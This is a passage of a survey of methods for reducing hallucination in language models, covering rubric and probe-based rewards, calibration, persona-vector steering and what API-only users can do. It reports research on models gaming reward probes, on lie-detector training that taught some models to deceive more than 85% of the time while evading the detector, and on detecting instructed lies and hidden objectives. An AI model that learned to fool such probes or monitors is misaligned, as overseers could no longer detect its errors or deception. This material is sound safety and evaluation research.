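where $G$ is 1 if every sentence has support, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

Two biographies might both contain no unsupported sentences and no optional points, while one covers two of five required points and the other covers all five. The first reward gives both a 1, so the model gains nothing by attempting the fuller one. Excluding the judge's preference, the mixed reward gives the less complete biography 0.63 and the fuller one 0.82.

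| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The mixed reward improved both measures, but its gain in support was less than a third of the gain from rewarding support alone. It worked better in a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it raised support from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 0.364 to 0.461. Rewarding support alone cut that model's coverage to 0.163.

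Rewarding support alone also harmed tasks that had little to do with facts. In creative writing, the share of Qwen's texts that a judge preferred to a fixed competitor's fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. With the mixed reward, it rose to 29.2% instead.

None of the rewards helped with biographies that the models had to write from memory. Almost every biography still contained at least one unsupported sentence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited knowledge of the people. A stricter reward can make such a biography shorter, but scoring it against a checklist doesn't teach the model the missing facts.

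### Calibration-aware generation

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration-aware generation, which lets a reasoning model consider doubtful facts without repeating them to the user. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its final answer on the reliable steps. For example, it might recall that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris and mark this as reliable, then recall a name for his first teacher and mark it as unreliable. The biography it writes would then give only the birthplace.

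To make the training data, Luo and colleagues had each model answer questions and used VeriScore to check every reasoning step. A step counted as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step, without adding new information. The rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers.

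Each model was fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples of labeled reasoning and rewritten answers. Smaller models then went through distillation, in which they wrote new answers and learned to match a larger model's token probabilities. The table gives average VeriScore F1@K, which combines precision and recall, on five sets of prompts.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
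| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Online, binary reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware, with distillation | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

Training a model to refuse whole prompts did badly, partly because refusing to write a biography over one doubtful date withholds everything else the model knows. But F1@K exaggerates the damage because it gives a refusal 0, the same score as an answer in which every claim is unsupported. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of grading.

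Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models used the labels. When they changed randomly chosen "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the final answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the labels influence what the model leaves out.

The Qwen models' final answers had 56% to 63% fewer tokens than before, and generation took 21% to 37% less time. The F1@K scores suggest that most of the removed text contained no useful facts, but VeriScore also labeled the training data, so part of the gain may come from fitting that metric better.

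### Models released in the second half of 2026

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) scores models the same way TruthRL rewards them. Its AA-Omniscience test, launched in November 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. The net score is therefore the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the percentage of right answers gives the error rate.

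The table applies this to three models. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. The figures for the other two models come from its earlier leaderboards.

| Model | Version | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
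| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 had the highest net score of any model in the newer version. It made half as many errors as Fable 5.1 on a harder set of questions without abstaining more, so the improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, or 57%, so when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. For example, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

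Which kind of model is better depends on the penalty for errors. If each error subtracted 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a program that never answered. Kalai and colleagues recommend including the penalty in the question, which might make the model abstain more.

Developers' reports give less detail. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

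OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day, the company briefly changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, then changed them back (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, hardly describes the test and omits even the number of questions. The 4.2% therefore can't be compared with the 4% for Gemini 4, which is defined differently.

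These figures do not show how the companies trained their models to abstain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the system card's summary of training had not meaningfully changed from earlier versions, so it does not explain why Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors. Three of the four researchers who argued against right-or-wrong grading worked at OpenAI, but Astra's lower hallucination rate does not show whether the company penalized wrong answers in training.

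## Activations as a training signal

Online training needs a score for every answer, and scoring by web search takes far more resources than running the probes that Obeso and colleagues used to flag invented names. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward itself, a method they call RLFR ("reinforcement learning from feature rewards"). They report that it reduced hallucination by 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. The trained weights alone achieve much less, because most of that reduction requires running the probes while the model writes.

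Prasad and colleagues all work for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability (methods for finding out what happens inside a neural network), so they have a commercial interest in the result. Another paper, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), also turns a model's internal signals into a reward.

### From a flagged claim to a reward

To get training data for the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from them and checked each claim twice with a web search. It marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest lacked enough evidence or got conflicting verdicts.

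They then trained four probes, each a small network that reads activations from Gemma's middle layers. The method works in four steps:

1. A localization probe scans the answer and marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model reads the flagged claim and must maintain, retract or correct it.
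4. A correction probe or a retraction probe scores the model's reply. These two probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the reply.

If a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as Beijing, a good correction gives Paris instead, and a good retraction states that the model isn't sure where he was born.

The original Gemma was poor at this task. When it reviewed claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported, it maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. Because retracting is so much easier, Prasad and colleagues made it worth less. If $p$ is the probe's estimate that the reply succeeds, the rewards are

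$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\cdot\mathrm{clip}(p-\lambda)$$

where clip keeps a number between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the replies and falls when they make up less. With $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a correction earns 0.80 and a retraction earns 0.65 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46. The frozen Gemma also judges the wording. A vague reply earns 0, and an unreadable one earns −0.2.

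The rest resembles GRPO, with a group of 32 replies to each flagged claim. The main experiment made 360 updates to the weights.

### Where the 58% comes from

The table gives the average number of hallucinations per answer on 999 test questions, calculated from the results of three runs.

| Setup | Hallucinations per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
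| Trained model, with replies placed in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| Same, after subtracting the errors the replies resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The first 10 points come from the trained model itself. This improvement is a side effect, because the reward scored only the replies to flagged claims, not the original answers.

Placing the replies in the running text accounts for another 35 points. When the probe flags a claim, the system stops the model, inserts its correction or retraction after the claim, and lets it continue from there. The text that follows contains fewer errors. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, suggests that the model avoids building on its earlier mistakes and may also become more careful in general. For instance, after retracting "Beijing" in a biography, the model is less likely to describe a childhood there.

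The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves. The false claim stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", but the evaluation counts the claim as resolved.

Someone who downloaded only the trained weights would therefore get the 10% reduction. Even without the training, the original Gemma hallucinated about 31% less when it had the same probe monitoring and inserted replies. The headline result also uses the probes to choose among 32 replies to each flagged claim, but this makes little difference, since a single reply gives a reduction of about 57%.

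Missed hallucinations limit the system most. In the tests with inserted replies, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were hallucinations (a precision of 0.85), but it missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations (a recall of 0.56). Of the 56 it caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

The monitor also wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma maintained 38% of these claims, but the trained model maintained almost none, probably because the reward gives credit for correcting and retracting claims but not for maintaining true ones.

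In about 3% of answers, an inserted reply disrupted everything after it. For example, one question was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. Partway through its answer, the model wrongly said it knew of no such case, then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written.

### Costs and other abilities

Over the first 300 updates, the probes scored about 9.8 million replies, using $3,818 of computing time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost at least $344,064, at $35 per thousand searches, or about 90 times as much.

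The comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked each of the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded nearly 700,000 replies. If each request used one search at the same price, the labeling would cost about $59,000. The saving on a single run is therefore much smaller than ninetyfold, although Goodfire can reuse the probes.

Alternatives that took less compute did worse. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 replies to each flagged claim, then selected one. The selected reply resolved the error 22% of the time when Gemma's own ratings were used to choose it and 34% of the time when the probes were used, so Gemma's activations contained information that its ratings did not reflect. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. Supervised fine-tuning on the labeled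 replies reduced hallucination by 39% in total with the probes running, but did not reduce it in the model's answers without them.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted replies, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by writing less. Inserted replies lowered the number to 59.1, but the share of claims that were hallucinations fell much further, from 28% to 16%. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time.

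Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, with the largest change a drop on MMLU from 69.2% to 67.2%. But the math results are hard to trust, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on MATH in this setup, while Google reports 83.8%. The setup could therefore have missed a decline in math ability.

A more serious weakness is that Gemini graded the final test with the same prompts it had used to label the training data. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, the probes can learn the same mistake, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they do not give an error rate. The test questions also come from the same collection as the training questions, so the results do not show how well the probes would work on other kinds of text.

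### Can a model learn to satisfy the probe?

A probe's score is an estimate of whether a reply is right. Training could raise the score by making the replies more accurate, but it could also teach the model to produce activations that score well even when the reply is wrong. The model would then keep hallucinating, and the probe would no longer detect it.

This is why Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy. The copy's activations depend only on the text it is given, so the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. Two results suggest that the precaution worked. As training went on, Gemini as well as the probes rated more replies successful. The reward probes also selected equally good replies when run on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not made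 the trained model's activations harder to read. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

A frozen copy still leaves open the possibility of wording that fools the probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models in a setting where this pays. Their lie detector, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, helped to label pairs of true and deceptive answers. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie is worth

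$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is more than 1 only when $t$ is below a third. But a model can learn which lies the detector misses, and then lying pays even if the detector catches most lies overall. Some models trained with GRPO ended up deceiving more than 85% of the time while evading the detector, even though it read the original model's activations. Training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong. DPO, with its fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

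RLFR is safer in one respect, because it has no built-in bonus for an undetected error. Its probes can still misjudge some replies, and training may make those replies more common.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, reports this kind of failure on arithmetic puzzles. A probe predicted whether a 0.5-billion-parameter model's solution was correct, with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Using it as the training reward lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 percentage points, because the model learned stylistic habits that had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, but a probe reading a frozen copy might have rewarded the same habits, since they were visible in the text. Multiplying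 the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the drop, but such a check is not as easy for a biography as it is for arithmetic.

Some AI safety researchers object to any training on a model's activations because they want to keep interpretability as an independent test of whether a finished model is deceptive, and they fear that such training will spoil the test. In the essay *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies that all training optimizes an imperfect substitute for what people want, and that experiments should determine whether activations are a worse substitute than outputs. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every few steps, which might eventually leave a model with no activations that any probe can read.

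Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. That would work only if the second set still works after training on the first, which Nanda lists among the open questions. The RLFR experiments show that the same probes still worked after 360 updates to a 12-billion-parameter model, but not whether other methods would, or whether the result holds for larger models and longer training.

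### Persona vectors

Activations can also influence training without serving as a reward. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a version of the extraction procedure that closely follows the original. A language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions. For hallucination, one instruction might tell the model to invent details when it is unsure, and the other might tell it to admit ignorance. The model then answers the same questions under both instructions. A judge scores the answers, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the trait appears under the first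 instruction but not the second. At one layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

The persona vector is the average of $v$ over the five pairs of instructions.

Like the best directions for inference-time intervention, $v$ is a difference of means. But computing it doesn't require statements labeled true or false, and it represents a general tendency to make things up rather than the truth of a particular statement.

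### Adding the vector to keep the trait out

Ordinary steering subtracts the hallucination vector while a model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, which pushes the model toward hallucination, and stops adding it afterward.

This can work because fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as it must to fit the training data. *Where is the Mind?* notes that fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Suppose that fitting the data requires activations to move a distance $d$ along $v$, and that steering already supplies a distance $\alpha$. The weights then have to supply only

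$$b = d - \alpha$$

If $d = 4$ and $\alpha = 3$, the weights learn a shift of 1 instead of 4, and only that shift remains once the researchers remove the vector. If $\alpha = 5$, the weights learn a shift of −1, and the finished model hallucinates less than it did before fine-tuning. Real training follows this arithmetic only roughly, because the data may encourage hallucination in ways that one vector doesn't capture.

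In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025) tried this on the problem Gekhman and colleagues had studied, that learning new facts encourages hallucination. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each worded in 20 ways. Another model rated Qwen's tendency to hallucinate from 0 to 100, based on 200 answers to 20 questions.

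Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Both kinds of steering could bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20. Steering the finished model at run time lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and clearly reduced the model's MMLU score, while preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and MMLU unchanged.

Chen and Arditi also fine-tuned the model on ordinary medical answers, which did not encourage hallucination. Preventative steering then lowered the hallucination score from its original level to about zero, as the simple formula predicts when $\alpha$ is larger than $d$. They did not measure whether the model had also started to refuse questions it could answer.

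### Incomplete suppression and side effects

In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested the method on harder data in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination itself, varied the steering strength, and used the HarmBench benchmark to measure how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table gives the results in percent. The second column shows how strongly the models still hallucinated at the highest steering strength.

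| Model | Hallucination, strongest steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Preventative steering removed less than a third of the trait in every model, and very little in Llama. The training data probably explains part of the difference from Chen and Arditi's result. They trained on true facts, which encourage hallucination only indirectly, while Tang and colleagues' examples demonstrated it. Tang and colleagues also added the vector at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer.

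The effect on harmful requests was much larger than the effect on hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the models more compliant, and adding the vector counteracted this. This side effect was welcome, but when Tang and colleagues used the sycophancy vector with Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores hardly moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single run.

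Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with several alternatives on traits such as sycophancy and hate speech, but not hallucination. Their method replaces the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce the unwanted trait, which they attach during fine-tuning and then discard. On average over nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more than preventative steering did, but the models also learned less of the desired behavior. A more selective version kept about as much of the desired behavior as preventative steering and still suppressed the unwanted trait more, but the results varied too much between experiments to establish the size of the advantage.

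## What a user with only API access can do

Most customers of a large commercial model reach it through an API, which takes in text and sends back the finished response with, at most, some log probabilities from the final layer. They can't run most of the methods described so far, because those methods read or change the model's weights, its activations or the predictions of its early layers.

This argument has two weak points. Some methods need internal access only during training, which the provider can do for the customer. The provider also chooses what its API returns and can change that at any time.

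### What each method needs

The table separates fitting a method (finding its probes, directions or new weights) from running it (producing answers with it).

| Method | Needed to fit it | Needed to run it | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier | Activations, labeled statements | Activations | Only with a second model that reads the text |
| Inference-time intervention | Activations, labeled answers | Changes to activations or weights | No |
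| DoLa | A choice of early layers | Early-layer predictions, control over each token | No |
| ROME and MEMIT | Activations and weights | The edited weights | No |
| Factuality tuning | Sampled answers, scores, changes to weights | The tuned weights | With hosted fine-tuning |
| Online training, including TruthRL | Fresh answers, a reward, changes to weights | The tuned weights | With hosted reinforcement fine-tuning |
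| RLFR (probes as rewards) | Activations, changes to weights | The tuned weights, plus probes for most of the benefit | No |
| Preventative steering | Changes to activations during training | The tuned weights | No |

A probe only reads activations, so a provider could support it by returning them with the text. Inference-time intervention changes activations while the model is writing, so returning them would not be enough. Factuality tuning doesn't require access to activations. Once the provider has changed the weights, the customer can use the tuned model by sending and receiving text, which is why companies can sell fine-tuning as a service.

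### Why log probabilities are not enough for DoLa

A user with only API access can't run DoLa, even though it works with probabilities. DoLa divides each token's final-layer probability by its early-layer probability, and an API can supply only the final-layer probability. Suppose the API reports a probability of 0.50 for "Seattle" and 0.40 for "Olympia" as the capital of Washington State. Two models with different early-layer probabilities could both produce these numbers.

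| | Early layer, Seattle | Early layer, Olympia | Ratio, Seattle | Ratio, Olympia | DoLa's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 | Olympia |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 40 | Seattle |

The customer sees the same report from both models, so no calculation based on it can always reproduce DoLa's choice.

The final-layer probabilities are easier to get. OpenAI's API can list up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. If the top token has more than a third of the probability, a list of 20 includes every token DoLa would consider, because 21 such tokens would add up to more than 1/3 + 20 × 1/30 = 1.

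A customer could replace the missing early layer with a small open-weight model that splits text into the same tokens. This method, contrastive decoding, made LLaMA-33B decline to comment on most TruthfulQA questions. The customer would also have to request one token at a time and send the growing text back after each one.

An API that gave the log probability of every token would reveal much more. The final layer turns its vector $h$ into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. If $w_i$ is the matrix row for token $i$, then

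$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

If a model's vectors have 4,096 entries, the log probabilities of about 4,100 suitable tokens would therefore determine $h$, apart from a fixed change of coordinates, but twenty are far too few. A customer who had all 4,100 could train a linear probe on them almost as if they were the final activations.

### What OpenAI's API returns

OpenAI lists log probabilities as an optional output in its API reference, but customers can't get them from some of its strongest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove the option unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so customers have to turn off reasoning to get log probabilities from those models.

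The same rule applies to temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Astra users therefore can't make even the simplest change to decoding, which is to move from sampling toward greedy choice. The "mid-turn steering" described in the guide means sending the model new instructions while it works, and does not involve editing its activations directly.

Customers can also request the model's reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which they can send back with a later request but can't read. They therefore can't use a judge that reads the reasoning, the method that best detected trained-in lies in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

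Documented options don't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tested four models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities for five tokens per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the developer requested two or more. Another developer later got 20 per position from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A product that uses log probabilities to flag doubtful answers could stop working without warning.

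### Hosted fine-tuning

A user with only API access usually can't change a model's weights, but hosted fine-tuning is the main exception. The user uploads training data, the provider trains a private version of the model, and the user accesses that version through the API without seeing its weights.

OpenAI has offered three forms of fine-tuning through its API. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes training on correct responses, often written by people. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes training on prompts with pairs of responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes scoring a reasoning model's own responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

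A customer with access to DPO could reproduce most of what Tian and colleagues did. The customer would sample answers through the API, score and pair them with separate software, upload all the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then upload the pairs for DPO.

In 2025, Microsoft documented that users of its Azure cloud service could train OpenAI models in this order, with supervised fine-tuning first and preference tuning second.

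The version that scores claims by consistency would cost more. Scoring Tian and colleagues' 2,880 training biographies would alone take about 1.15 million short answers, at about 20 claims per biography and 20 answers per claim. Mask-DPO might not be possible, because it leaves individual sentences out of the loss, while the example in Microsoft's documentation gives a whole preferred answer and a whole rejected one.

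A customer could in principle use reinforcement fine-tuning to imitate TruthRL. If a service accepts only scores from 0 to 1, the customer could replace TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with 1, 0.5 and 0. When training compares each answer's score with the group's average, as GRPO does, the same answers still score above and below average.

Hosted training carries the same risks as any other fine-tuning. The customer should build the training pairs from the model's own answers, because training on new facts can increase hallucination. Even tuning Llama 3 on biographies it had written itself made it worse at short questions and at questions with false premises, so the customer should test the tuned model on both before using it.

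OpenAI is also closing the service. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's current retirement schedule, except the o4-mini date, which comes from an earlier version, *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost access to training |
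| October 23, 2026 | Planned shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned at the last opportunity will therefore work for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted, and wrote that supervised fine-tuning worked only with GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only with o4-mini. If so, no model has been available for reinforcement fine-tuning since October.

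OpenAI's reference page for the newer GPT-6 Astra lists fine-tuning as not supported. The schedule covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out private agreements with large customers.

In July 2025, Microsoft announced DPO for the whole GPT-4.1 family in a blog post, *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025). Ten months later, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its own fine-tuning service. Anyone who plans to reduce hallucination through hosted training therefore has to consider how long the provider will support both the training and the resulting model.

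### Using an open-weight model

A customer can avoid these limits by running a model with public weights in software they control, on their own or rented machines. Every method in the first table then becomes possible. Using such a model through someone else's API doesn't help much, because the API may still return only text.

Recording activations from medium-sized models takes modest computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did so for four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The two smaller models each fit on one 80 GB GPU, and the two larger ones each needed two. Processing about 20,800 short conversations took 2.4 GPU-hours in total. Fine-tuning a model of this size would take considerably more.

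The main cost is giving up the closed model. If the open-weight model knows less, it may hallucinate more even with a probe attached.

A customer can also have the closed model write the text and an open-weight model check it. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text written by other models. The customer could also sample several answers from the closed model and keep the one with the best probe score. The check is weaker when it depends on information that only the closed model has, such as a fact the open-weight model never learned.

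Some websites let people see a model's activations without running the model themselves. In November, Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring neural networks' internals, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. It also hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) developed this lens to read the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Such sites are useful for research, but they don't give customers access to a closed model's activations.

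Users who work only with text can still use retrieval to give the model relevant documents, and GPT-6 Astra's API includes web search as a tool. They can also resample, asking the same question several times and flagging answers that vary, though this misses errors that the model repeats. Their prompts can include examples of true answers, or state the penalty for a wrong answer to encourage the model to abstain when it is unsure.

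### How much access helps in detecting lies

Goyal and colleagues measured what an outsider gains from each level of access to a model. They were mainly interested in auditors, who test a company's model independently, but an auditor with only API access has the same limits as a customer.

In each conversation, a user asks whether one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is true, and the model is instructed in the system prompt either to be truthful or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

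The researchers trained small neural networks to tell the lies from the honest replies. They varied the level of access, the number of labeled conversations (100 to 3,000) and the network's size. At the lowest level of access, the network received only the text of the question and the reply. The next level added eight statistics about the reply's log probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. Higher levels added activations, starting near the final layer and moving toward the input. The table gives the average AUC for the largest network and 3,000 conversations.

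| Model | Text | With log probabilities | With one layer of activations | With six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Access to a single layer provided most of the benefit of access to the model's internals. On average, more data did not make up for lacking that layer. The AUC was 0.924 with one layer and 100 conversations, compared with 0.904 with text and log probabilities from 3,000 conversations. For Mistral, however, the larger dataset did better than the single layer. Making the network 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035 on average at any level of access.

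The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of activations, because the text-only detector was very simple. Its input was a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, without their order, and it had no outside knowledge of cities or chemical elements. A capable language model could check the facts in the same reply. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources, so the first column is a lower bound on what someone with only text could achieve.

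The activations also contained information that the text-only detector was not given, because the researchers recorded them by running each whole conversation through the model, including the instruction to deceive. The network may have learned to recognize signs of that instruction as well as signs of a lie, and a customer who wrote the instruction would already know it was there.

Tests on other kinds of lies support this concern. With all six layers and 3,000 conversations, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on lies unlike those in the training data. In one test, a user with a stated harmful purpose asked a multiple-choice question, and the model chose a different letter from its usual answer. The AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Detectors that used only text and log probabilities did slightly better on this test than those that also used activations.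 Detectors that used activations also tended to get worse at recognizing new kinds of lies when trained on more conversations.

In all these tests the model had learned, or appeared to have learned, the right answer. Hallucinations often occur because a model hasn't learned the answer, so the results can't show how much using activations would help with those errors.

### Why companies keep the internals closed

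According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist giving users more access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. They point out that people have already used ordinary APIs to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data, copy its abilities into other models and get around its safeguards. Activations and full log probabilities would give someone copying a model more to learn from than text alone.

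Letting users change activations carries an additional risk, because a direction that makes a model less likely to refuse could be as easy to add as one that makes it more truthful. It would also complicate the service, since providers usually process many customers' requests together and each customer might want a different change.

Bandwidth is a weak reason for refusing API users limited access to activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each, or about 655,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, sending every activation for a 1,000-token answer would take 1.3 GB, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. But one layer's activations, averaged over the whole answer, would take only 16 KB, and a single layer gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection tests.

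A provider could reveal even less by running a customer's probe itself and returning only the score. It would still have to limit the number of probes. A linear probe with weights $w$ returns $w\cdot h$, so someone who submitted 8,192 independent probes for the same answer could work out every entry of $h$.

### Access for auditors and monitoring by providers

The strongest argument for access beyond the API is that it helps independent oversight. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data discovered it, while a team with only API access did not.

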